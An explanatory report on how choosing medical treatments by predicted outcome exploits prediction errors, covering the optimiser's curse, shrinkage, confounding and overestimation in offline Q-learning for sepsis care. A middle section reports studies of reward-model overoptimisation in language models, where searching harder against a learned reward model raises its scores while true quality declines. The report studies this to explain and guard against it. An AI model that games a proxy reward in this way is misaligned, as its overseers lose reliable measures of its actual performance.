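# Choosing treatments by predicted outcome: how optimisation exploits prediction errors, and how to guard against it

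## What it means to choose a treatment by its predicted outcome

A statistical model fitted to the records of past patients can estimate how a new patient would fare under each available treatment. Choosing a treatment by its predicted outcome means giving the patient the one with the best estimate. Doctors already use simple versions of this. They prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and in small cell lung cancer they use prognostic scores to avoid giving patients with a poor outlook a treatment expected to be futile. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give both examples in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. More ambitious projects search by computer through many treatments, or whole courses of treatment, for the best predicted result. Zhao (2026) reviews such work on sepsis, mechanical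 ventilation and chronic disease in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, and warns that a good score on a historical dataset is no evidence of better care.

The search selects treatments by their predicted outcomes, which can differ from what happens to the patient. If the predictions for some treatments are too high, the search tends to choose those treatments, and the resulting policy can do worse than predicted and sometimes worse than the care it replaced.

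### From records to a policy

Researchers start with a set of records, each containing a description of a patient, the treatment that patient received and the outcome. They fit an outcome predictor to these records, which is a model that estimates the outcome from a patient's description and a treatment. For each patient, a program then searches the available treatments for the one with the best estimated outcome.

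In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) studied 1,181 patients with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, who were in remission and taking traditional Chinese herbal medicine to stay there. The data covered 4,141 intervals between consecutive scheduled visits. For each interval, the data included the patient's condition (markers of inflammation, a symptom score, and how regularly the patient took the medicine), the intensity of the herbal treatment in three grades, and the gain in remission by the next visit. They fitted a predictor to these intervals and used it to find the best grade for each patient, after subtracting a penalty for intensive treatment while the disease was quiet. By the predictor's estimates, the resulting policy scores 0.552 on average, compared with 0.063 for the doctors' own choices.

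Some notation helps to say what such a number is. Write x for what the records hold about a patient, a for a treatment, and f(x, a) for the average outcome that patients like x would really have on treatment a, scaled so that higher is better. Nobody knows f. The predictor supplies an estimate of it, f̂(x, a). A treatment policy π is a rule that assigns a treatment π(x) to each patient, and the plug-in policy, π̂, is the rule that always takes the best estimate:

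π̂(x) = the treatment a with the largest f̂(x, a)

Every policy then has a predicted value and a true value:

V̂(π) = the average over patients of f̂(x, π(x))

V(π) = the average over patients of f(x, π(x))

The optimistic bias of the plug-in policy is its predicted value minus its true value, V̂(π̂) − V(π̂). If predicted survival under the policy is 80% but only 74% of patients would survive, the optimistic bias is 6 percentage points. The policy would still be an improvement if survival under current care were 70%, although it would raise survival by 4 points instead of the predicted 10. But if survival under current care were 76%, a hospital that adopted the policy because of its predicted value would lower survival by 2 points.

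The 0.552 in the colitis study is a predicted value. The true value is unknown because nobody has yet treated patients by the policy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the figure depends on the accuracy of the fitted model. They also penalised intensive treatment on clinical grounds, since it brings cost, extra medicines and safety monitoring. Without that penalty, a pure plug-in policy, which takes the best-scoring grade for each patient, would score at least 0.864, because the same model gives that score to intensifying treatment for everyone.

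### Why accuracy on past patients does not settle the matter

An ordinary risk model predicts less than a doctor needs to know to choose a treatment. As *From algorithms to action* (2022) explains, it estimates the chance of an outcome on the assumption that doctors will keep treating patients as they always have. That assumption becomes false once doctors start using the model to choose treatments.

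Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to keep the therapy for patients with the best chance of surviving six months, and its researchers build a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model correctly ranks those patients low, and they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped. More of them now die early, which widens the gap in survival between fast and slow tumours. The model therefore separates the two groups at least as well as before, and the deployment will look like a success to anyone who checks only the model's accuracy.

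They also prove that good performance on historical data, even data from other hospitals, does not guarantee that the new policy helps. Another theorem covers models that were well calibrated on the old data, meaning that their predicted risks matched observed frequencies. Such a model can stay well calibrated after deployment only if the new policy changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where the treatment has no effect. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no patient feature and a past practice of treating everyone or no one. Real practice is more complicated, but the underlying reason for these results, that using a model changes who gets treated, does not depend on those assumptions.

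The model in the radiotherapy example had no input for treatment. A predictor of the form f̂(x, a) does, so it can predict a patient's outcome under different treatments. But its data still come from patients who each received only one treatment. The records don't show the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same patient on a different treatment. Testing the predictor on more past patients therefore mostly checks its predictions for the treatments that doctors tended to give.

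Suppose that of every 100 past patients of the same kind, 95 received drug A and 5 received drug B. The predictor is exactly right about A but 20 percentage points too high about B, so its average error over these patients is only 1 point. If the inflated estimate puts B ahead, the plug-in policy gives B to all patients of this kind, and the predicted value for them is 20 points too high.

### Behaviour policy, overlap and confounding

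The behaviour policy is the way clinicians chose treatments in the records. It determines which combinations of patient and treatment a predictor has examples of. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, for example, the behaviour policy is the physicians' observed choice among 18 possible actions.

Overlap is the condition that patients of each kind had some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. It can be very limited in intensive care data. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* covers 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Clinicians gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time, in keeping with the custom of starting with two to three litres of fluid. All the combinations that include a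 vasopressor share the remaining 15% of the data, so a given dose may hardly occur for a given kind of patient. Combinations that are rare or absent in the training records are out of distribution, and for them f̂ is an extrapolation. A bigger dataset may not solve this, because, as Zhao points out, even millions of records can contain almost no information about a rare treatment in a rare kind of patient.

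Confounding is distortion that arises because something unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Take septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. A doctor may know that surgeons have already drained the abscess behind the infection, and so may give less drug treatment. The patient recovers because of the drainage. If the records omit the drainage, the lighter drug treatment looks like the cause of the recovery, and the predictor will score it too high for patients whose abscess is still there. This can happen even with treatments that doctors give every day, so plentiful overlap doesn't prevent it, and adding more records with the same gap doesn't reduce the distortion.

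### Single decisions and sequences of decisions

For a one-off decision, such as the dose of a drug on admission, the search needs only f̂(x, a). Yao, Bastani and colleagues (2025) set up the problem this way in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*. Doctors cannot try one treatment after another on a patient to see which works best, so the search has to use a stand-in for f, which may be a machine-learning model or a digital twin (a simulation model adjusted to the individual patient). In the paper's method, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, propose treatment plans, and the stand-in scores them.

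A digital twin can build in known physiology, which a purely statistical predictor lacks, but it is still an estimate. The mechanisms behind a patient's response may be partly unknown, and patient data for fitting the simulation are often scarce. Yao and colleagues stress that, with any kind of stand-in, the patient being treated may also differ from those who supplied the data, for instance because the data came from another hospital.

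Intensive care rarely comes down to one decision. A patient in septic shock may need fluids, then a vasopressor, then more or less of each as the hours pass, and every choice alters the condition that the next choice has to deal with. Researchers usually treat such problems with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that looks for good policies over sequences of decisions. Offline reinforcement learning does so from fixed records, without trying the policy on patients. In clinical terms, according to *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*, the state is a description of the patient's condition, the action is the treatment decision, and the reward is the change in condition that follows. A policy now assigns a treatment to each state. The total outcome adds up the rewards over the whole stay, usually with less weight on later ones:

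G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

The Q-function is the counterpart of f̂. Q(s, a) is the predicted total future outcome of giving treatment a in state s and then following a stated policy. *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson’s disease using reinforcement learning* defines the value of a medication choice in this way. The plug-in policy chooses the treatment with the largest Q in each state. Q is harder to estimate than a one-off outcome because its value for the first hour depends on everything expected in the hours that follow. Li and colleagues also call their fitted model a Q model, but by their description it predicts only the gain up to the next visit.

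*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer sequence of decisions. Each hour, the decision was whether to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first one. The state consisted of 14 hourly measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, over up to 120 hours. With γ at 0.99, a reward one day ahead keeps about 79% of its weight, and one five days ahead keeps about 30%.

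Kalimouttou and colleagues derived a rule for starting vasopressin from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and compared it with practice in 10,217 patients elsewhere. Doctors had started the drug in 31% of those patients, but 87% would have received it under the rule. At least 56 in every 100 patients would therefore have been given a drug they never got, and any estimate of its effect on them has to come from other people's outcomes. Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81), but the researchers did not test the rule on patients, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

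Their data lack the source of the infection and the time taken to control that source, either of which could be a confounder. They calculate that hidden factors would have to raise both the likelihood of following the rule and mortality by more than 45% to explain the result away entirely. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, find that only moderately reassuring, since relatively small unrecorded differences could still influence the result. They also object that 14 current measurements leave out how the patient arrived at them, so two patients with the same numbers but quite different histories count as being in the same state.

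### A wrong endpoint and a wrong prediction

Even perfect predictions would not help if the endpoint, the outcome that the search maximises, were a poor measure of health. In an example from Zhao, a policy that scores well on short hospital stays may do so by sending people home too early. Murray and colleagues raise the same worry about the vasopressin study, where a death subtracts 20 points and a reduction in norepinephrine dose adds 1. Small rewards can add up over the hours until they outweigh a death. Before discounting, this takes 21 dose reductions, or fewer if the patient's score includes other small rewards. The result did depend on the weights, and was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every component of the reward the same weight.

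Often no single endpoint is the obvious choice. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* derives three policies for treating low blood pressure in intensive care. One policy's reward is based on blood pressure, another's on the estimated probability of death, and the third's on survival. All three score better than current practice by the study's own estimates, but that does not settle which one a patient should want.

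A wrong prediction is a different fault, in which the endpoint, such as survival, is sound but f̂ is mistaken about how a treatment affects it. In principle, one can tell the two faults apart by carrying out the policy and measuring the endpoint. If the predictions were too high, the measured value falls short of the predicted one, and the shortfall is the optimistic bias. The two values may match exactly when the endpoint was wrong, even though the patients are no healthier. The faults need separate fixes, since a more accurate model does not make length of stay a good goal. The rest of this report deals with wrong predictions of a sound endpoint.

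## How picking the best prediction selects for overestimates

A hypothetical hospital treats a severe infection with one drug at one of three doses. It has data on 1,920 patients whose recorded characteristics are similar. The doctors chose doses for reasons unrelated to each patient's prognosis, so there is no confounding.

| Dose | Patients | Survivors | Observed survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
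| Low | 400 | 316 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Standard | 1,500 | 1,230 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| High | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The last column is the survival rate the hospital would see if it gave every patient that dose. Nobody at the hospital knows these figures.

The outcome predictor in this example is the observed survival rate at each dose, so the plug-in policy gives every patient the high dose. The policy's predicted value is 0.90 and its true value is 0.74, an optimistic bias of 16 percentage points. About 81.5% of patients survive under the doctors' existing mix of doses, so switching to the plug-in policy would cause seven or eight extra deaths per 100 patients.

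The records contain no mistake. At a true survival rate of 0.74, the hospital should expect about 15 survivors among 20 patients, and it will see 18 or more about 8% of the time. With 17 survivors, the high dose would still have ranked first, at 0.85 against 0.82 for the standard dose, and the chance of 17 or more is about 20%. Across many hospitals with records like these, the average estimate for the high dose would be exactly right. But if we ignore the much smaller role of luck at the other two doses, about one hospital in five would switch to the high dose, and every one of those would overestimate its survival rate by at least 11 points. The other hospitals would choose the standard dose, so their errors in estimating the high dose would do no harm.

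### The optimiser's curse

Harrison and March described this kind of disappointment in 1984, and Smith and Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even when estimates are right on average, the largest of them tends to be too high.

The proof is short. For patients of one kind, let f̂(a) be the estimate for treatment a and f(a) its true value. Suppose that every estimate is unbiased, meaning that f̂(a) equals f(a) on average over repeated datasets. Let â be the treatment with the largest estimate and a\* the treatment that is truly best. Then f̂(â) is at least as large as f̂(a\*), because â has the largest estimate of all. On average, f̂(a\*) equals f(a\*). And f(a\*) is at least as large as f(â), because no treatment is truly better than a\*. Therefore:

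average of f̂(â) ≥ f(a\*) ≥ average of f(â)

The gap between the two ends is the average optimistic bias, so it cannot be negative. It is positive whenever the errors are large enough that a worse treatment sometimes gets the best prediction.

The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options and the size of the errors. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the winning estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average with 2 options, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100. So if a comparison covers 100 equally good treatments, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the winner looks about 7.5 points better than it is on average.

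Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, because the best option is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, give figures for three options. The average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations when the three are equally good, 0.54 when each is one standard deviation better than the next, 0.21 at a separation of two and 0.07 at three. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported. At a separation of one standard deviation, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is still well above its true value on average.

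These errors do not cancel out over many patients, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He considers a decision tree in which each group of patients has a choice of two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate in each group and then averaging those estimates systematically overstates the value of the whole tree. Suppose that there are 1,000 groups, that the two options are equally good in all of them, and that each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The higher estimate in each group is then too high by an average of 0.56 × 5, or 2.8 points. Averaging over all 1,000 groups reduces the random error but does not remove this bias.

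Gelman also points out that the decisions need not be bad. If every estimate has an error of about the same size and nothing else is known about the options, the one with the largest estimate is still the best choice available, and only its predicted value needs correcting. The dosing example is worse because its standard errors differ so much, at about 2 points for the low dose, 1 point for the standard dose and 10 points for the high dose. Estimates for a treatment with few records vary more, so it is far more likely than a common treatment to rank first by luck, and the plug-in policy does not adjust for this.

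### Shrinkage

The oldest remedy is to pull each estimate towards a common value, and to pull hardest where there is least data. Smith and Winkler used a Bayesian analysis of this kind, and so did Gelman and his co-authors in a paper a year later. One simple version adds imaginary patients to each dose. With w imaginary patients, 80% of whom survive, the estimate becomes:

shrunk estimate = (survivors + 0.80 × w) / (patients + w)

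With w = 100, the estimates are 0.792 for the low dose, 0.819 for the standard dose and 0.817 for the high dose. The policy therefore chooses the standard dose, whose predicted value is almost exactly its true value. With w = 50, the standard dose's estimate is still 0.819 but the high dose's rises to 0.829, so the policy again gives everyone the high dose. The choice switches between the two doses at about 86 imaginary patients.

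The weight reflects a belief about how much treatments differ. A weight of 100 corresponds to believing that the true survival rates of different doses typically lie within about 4 percentage points of 0.80, and a weight of 50 to believing they lie within about 6. Few doctors could say with confidence which weight is right, yet here the choice determines whether patients get the best dose or the worst. An analyst can estimate the spread from the data when there are many comparable treatments, but three doses are too few.

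If the belief is right, shrinkage removes the curse completely. The shrunk estimate is then the average true value of all treatments that would have produced the same records. Picking the largest estimate doesn't change this, because the choice uses only information that the estimate already takes into account. But this holds only on average, and individual estimates can still be too high. Even with a weight of 100, the high dose in the example scores almost 8 points above its true value.

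### Errors that more records remove, and errors they leave

So far chance has been the only source of error, and chance errors shrink as records accumulate. The standard error for a treatment is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients who received it. To bring the standard error for the high dose down from 10 points to 1, the hospital would need about 1,900 patients on that dose. If doctors keep giving it to 20 of every 1,920 patients, the hospital would need about 185,000 records in total.

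Other errors may remain however long the hospital waits. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) traces the optimistic bias to the predictor's errors at the treatments the policy chooses, whatever caused those errors. An overestimate caused by choosing the wrong model raises the predicted value just as one caused by bad luck does, and the plug-in policy selects for both. The paper illustrates this with two deliberately simple constructions.

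#### A straight line through a curved dose response

In the first, the model is misspecified, so no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true relationship. The treatment t is a number between 0 and 1, such as a dose as a fraction of the maximum. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. Past doses are drawn uniformly at random from the full range, the outcomes contain no noise, and the data is unlimited.

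The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, f̂(t) = βt. The least-squares slope is the average of t × f(t) divided by the average of t². The first average is (1 + t₀)/6 and the second is 1/3, so the slope is (1 + t₀)/2. If the peak is at t₀ = 0.9, the slope is 0.95. Because the line slopes upward, the plug-in policy chooses the maximum dose, where the predicted outcome is 0.95 and the true outcome is 0. The data included the best dose, 0.9, but the line predicts an outcome of 0.855 there, when the true outcome is 1.

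The mean squared error of this line over the past doses is 0.0325. The outcomes have a variance of only 0.083, so the line leaves almost two-fifths of the variation unexplained, which might make a careful analyst suspicious. If the peak is moved to 0.99, the mean squared error drops to 0.0033, or 4% of the variance, and the fit no longer gives a reason for suspicion. Yet the predicted outcome at the maximum dose rises to 0.995, while the true outcome is still 0. The fit is excellent because the region where the line is badly wrong now holds only 1% of the data.

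More records, or a second model fitted to a separate sample, would give the same line. Bastani and colleagues concede that a real outcome would seldom collapse over such a tiny change in treatment. They needed the sudden drop because their example has only one variable. A real predictor may have dozens of inputs, which leaves many more combinations where a model can be badly wrong with little effect on its average error. Anyone who plotted the outcomes in the one-variable case would also see the drop, but no such plot exists for dozens of inputs.

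#### A penalty that flatters the rare treatment

A more flexible model could fit the collapse. But flexible models also fit the noise in their data, so analysts use regularisation, which penalises complicated or extreme fits. The second construction shows that regularisation can also cause an optimistic bias, even when the model can represent the truth exactly.

Suppose that there are two drugs and that nearly all past patients received drug B. Let x be a patient's fitness, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let t be 1 for drug B and 0 for drug A. The true outcome is bx plus noise. Fitter patients do better by the same amount on either drug, and no policy for choosing between the drugs can improve anything. The analyst fits a model in which fitness may matter differently under each drug:

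f̂(x, t) = c₁t + c₂x + c₃tx

The correct coefficients are 0, b and 0. But for patients on drug B, t is 1 and tx equals x, so their records determine only the sum of c₂ and c₃. Data from patients on drug A could show how to divide that sum, but there are too few of them to affect the fit much. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The coefficients c₂ and c₃ add b² to the sum of squares if one is b and the other is 0, but only b²/2 if each is b/2, so both are about b/2 in the fitted model.

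The predictions for drug B are then right, at bx. The predictions for drug A are bx/2, so fitness appears to matter only half as much on the rare drug. If b is 10 points on a recovery scale, a frail patient two standard deviations below average fitness will end up 20 points below average on either drug, but the model predicts a shortfall of only 10 points on drug A. For patients of above-average fitness, the model underestimates drug A. The plug-in policy therefore gives drug A to everyone of below-average fitness and drug B to the rest, so it chooses drug A exactly where the predictions for it are too high. The predicted gain, averaged over the whole population, is b/(2√(2π)), or about 2 points on this scale, but the true gain is zero.

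Tests on past patients would not reveal the problem, because nearly all of them took drug B. Neither would refitting the model to fresh samples, because the penalty splits the coefficient the same way each time. Bastani and colleagues prove that the model can become arbitrarily accurate and stable while the optimistic bias stays above about 0.13b. In their simulation of refugee placement, no assignment could raise employment, yet the predictive models predicted large gains.

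More data will in principle fix this, if the model can represent the truth and the penalty weakens as evidence builds up. In the proof, though, the rare treatment's share of the records shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, there would eventually be enough patients on drug A to estimate the coefficients accurately.

Ridge regression is a kind of shrinkage, which is meant to reduce chance errors, but here it causes errors because of the value it shrinks estimates towards. Adding imaginary patients with 80% survival lowers an estimate that luck has pushed above 0.80, but it also raises the estimate for any treatment that does worse than that. The ridge penalty likewise pulls predictions for frail patients on the rare drug towards an average outcome, which is too good for them. Shrinking all estimates towards the same value works when the treatments and patients are roughly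 interchangeable before anyone has seen the data, but frail patients can be expected to do worse than fit ones.

#### Asthma as a sign of low risk

Confounding is the most persistent of these errors. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the computer scientist Rich Caruana describes a well-known case. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them as outpatients. One model, a set of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk.

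Asthmatics with pneumonia in the data did die less often than other patients, because they got faster and more intensive care. According to slides by Caruana (2017), doctors regarded them as very high-risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

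As with any confounding, more records from the same hospitals would not have helped, and neither would shrinkage. Suppose the doctors in the dosing example had reserved the high dose for unusually robust patients, and 9,000 out of 10,000 of them survived, although survival would still be 0.74 if everyone received that dose. Adding 100 imaginary patients lowers the estimate only from 0.9 to 0.899, because the formula corrects for small samples and the error here comes from which patients received the dose.

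The project also had neural networks, which were more accurate than the rules but impossible for people to read. Caruana reasoned that the networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too, since the rules had, and that removing it would leave any others the rules had missed. The researchers found the asthma error because someone who knew medicine read a rule and saw that it made no sense.

### Why a harder search widens the gap

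The hospital in the dosing example chose one dose for everyone. Suppose it now divides the patients into ten equal groups by age and kidney function and chooses a dose for each group. Suppose too that the groups do not really differ in how they respond. Each group has two patients who received the high dose. Only two patients died at that dose, so in at least eight groups both high-dose patients survived, and the observed survival rate there is 100%. The plug-in policy gives those groups the high dose and keeps the rest on the standard dose. If eight groups switch, and the standard dose scores 0.82 in the other two, the policy's predicted value is 0.96 and its true value is 0.76. The optimistic bias has risen from 16 points to 20 or 21, although the records are the same.

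The search has more chances to find an overestimate when the policy is finer, the list of treatments is longer, or the choice repeats every hour. With repeated choices, errors can also build up from one decision to the next. With a continuous treatment, such as a combination of infusion rates, a program usually starts from a known treatment and moves step by step in whichever direction raises the prediction fastest. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this approach, mainly in the design of proteins, materials and neural networks. Each step can take the program further from the data, where predictions are less reliable, and the search tends to settle where the model's predictions are too high. The number and size of the steps determine how hard the program searches.

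Whether a harder search merely exaggerates the benefit or actually does harm depends on the errors. Suppose that each candidate's predicted value is its true value plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. The average true value of a candidate with a given prediction is then:

true value = overall mean + (prediction − overall mean) × S / (S + N)

where S is the variance of the true values, N is the variance of the noise, and the noise averages zero. This is shrinkage again. If the two variances are equal, half of every predicted gain is real. The gap keeps growing as the search goes on, but so does the true value, and it would never pay to stop early. For the true value to fall, the errors have to be of another kind, such as errors that get worse far from the data.

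Researchers have measured both effects in language models, where a reward model corresponds to the outcome predictor. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used models from the GPT-3 generation and replaced the human judges with one large reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth and called the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then searched for answers that scored well on the smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted score.

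In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of the search by the distance d between the original and the optimised policy, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. These two curves fitted the gold reward, relative to its starting point:

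best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to results they had already seen.

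They attribute part of the shortfall to noise like that in the formula with S and N. Such noise cannot make the gold reward fall, so they expect the decline to come mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which they stop improving. The prediction for the high dose in the straight-line construction has the same fault. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. More training data gave higher gold rewards and less decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

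The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. They had no gold reward, so they used GPT-4's judgements of the answers instead.

A more recent study asks how hard one can afford to search with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain from M comparisons when the KL divergence may not exceed K:

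true gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to a new question, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of k independent, normally distributed values lies at most about σ√(2 log k) above the mean. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further searching cannot raise this bound but can still lead to worse answers.

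The experiments testing this prediction used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true gain that any strength of search achieved. For the smallest models trained on error-free comparisons, growth with √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in this gain, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M did about as well as √(log M), so the experiments are stronger evidence that the gain grows very slowly than that it follows this exact formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by about 40%.

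The practical advice is to let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. For best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so the number of candidates can grow about in proportion to the number of comparisons. The advice does not carry over directly to medicine. The theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed, and that the choice of which answers to compare is unrelated to their quality, whereas doctors choose treatments because they expect them to work. A computer can also measure the gold reward for millions of answers, but in medicine each point on the corresponding curve would require treating a group of patients by the policy. Before then, a hospital can see only the predicted values, which keep rising as it searches harder.

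Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, find a related limit on searching for new designs using fixed data. They argue that models should be trained to rank designs rather than to minimise average prediction error, because the search only needs the model to rank the best designs above clearly worse ones. This would not have helped the hospital, because the data from its 20 high-dose patients produced a wrong ranking as well as a wrong estimate. In their analysis, the main source of error is the mismatch between the training data and the designs close to the optimum. When that mismatch is large enough, no method that relies only on the existing data, including ranking, can avoid over-optimistic predictions. A hospital would face this problem if its doctors had hardly ever tried the best treatment.

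## How errors build up over a sequence of treatment decisions

When a patient needs a new treatment decision every few hours, each decision is another chance to choose a treatment whose outcome is overestimated. The usual methods also calculate each step's prediction from the next step's, so a prediction error late in a patient's stay passes back to every earlier decision that could lead to that point.

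### Q-learning on fixed records

Q-learning is a standard way to estimate a Q-function. Each entry in the records gives a patient's state s, the treatment a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′, perhaps four hours later. The algorithm starts with rough guesses for all the values of Q and goes through the entries again and again, updating one value each time:

target = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all treatments a′)

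new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a))

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the old value towards the target. When the patient's stay ends at this step, the target is the final reward. Otherwise, the target is calculated as if the patient will get the best treatment from the next step onwards, whatever the doctors actually did. This lets Q-learning find a policy better than the doctors' own, because it can combine the good early care of some patients with the good later care of others who passed through the same state.

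But the algorithm doesn't know which treatment is best in s′, so it picks the one with the largest estimate. Because of the optimiser's curse, that estimate tends to be too high, and it becomes part of the target for the previous step.

Suppose that the reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so that Q is roughly the predicted chance of survival. Suppose too that each step adds an excess of 0.01. At the last step the excess is 0.01, at the step before it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, and so on. Three days contain 18 four-hour steps, so the first decision has an excess of:

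0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁷) = 1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.17

Predicted survival is then 17 percentage points too high, slightly more than the optimistic bias in the dosing example, even though each step adds at most one point.

Small standard errors can produce an excess of 0.01. A standard error of 1.2 percentage points is enough with three equally good treatments, and half a point is enough with 25. To get the standard error down to half a point at a survival rate of 80%, a hospital would need more than 6,000 patients on each treatment in each state. Real differences between treatments reduce the excess, as they do for single decisions.

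As in the dosing example, the excess tends to be largest where there is the least data. A treatment that leads patients into poorly documented states can therefore score too high, and the policy then steers patients towards those states.

### Why the records never correct the error

A program that learns by acting corrects many of its overestimates. If it overrates a move in a game, it plays the move, loses, and lowers its estimate. A program that learns from fixed records can't try the treatment it overrates, so no disappointing result enters the data to correct the estimate.

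Suppose no recorded patient in state s′ received a large dose of vasopressor without fluids. Then no entry updates Q for that combination. A table of values keeps its starting guess, while a neural network extrapolates a value from other combinations. The algorithm still includes that value when it looks for the largest Q(s′, a′). If the value is the highest, it enters the target for every treatment that leads to s′, and further passes through the records only spread the error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called this problem extrapolation error in 2019 and proposed restricting the search to actions like those in the data.

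An older remedy deals with errors due to chance. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-functions and updates them on different entries. One chooses the next treatment and the other scores it:

target for Q₁ = r + γ × Q₂(s′, â), where â is the treatment with the largest Q₁(s′, a′)

If a treatment's score in Q₁ is inflated by chance, its score in Q₂ is probably not inflated too, so the target no longer tends to be too high.

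Splitting the data may not improve the choice of treatment, however. Suppose the hospital in the dosing example splits its 20 high-dose patients into two groups of ten, using one to choose the dose and the other to estimate its survival rate. If the true survival rate is 0.74, the first group will contain nine or ten survivors about 22% of the time, which is enough to rank the high dose first. The second group then gives an unbiased estimate, 0.74 on average, but the hospital has still chosen the worst dose. Without the split, it would have chosen that dose about 20% of the time.

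Using two estimates also protects only against errors that they do not share, and both are affected by confounding and by a complete lack of data on a treatment. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) both use neural-network versions of the method to learn sepsis policies. In Sun and Tang's version, the second network is a slowly updated average of the first, so the two have learned from the same patients and will share many of their mistakes. Sun and Tang therefore add the kind of restriction that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed. Other methods, such as conservative Q-learning, lower the scores of unfamiliar treatments during training.

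### Errors in a model of how patients change

Researchers can also fit a model of how patients change from one step to the next. For each state s and treatment a, the model estimates the probability of every possible next state s′. A program can then simulate any number of patients and find the policy under which the simulated patients do best.

Small errors in such a model compound. If it sends 5% of patients to a wrong state at each step, the share of simulated patients who get through 18 steps without an error is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. Predicted survival could then be wrong by up to 60 percentage points. With an error rate of 1%, it could be wrong by up to 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 points, the same as before.

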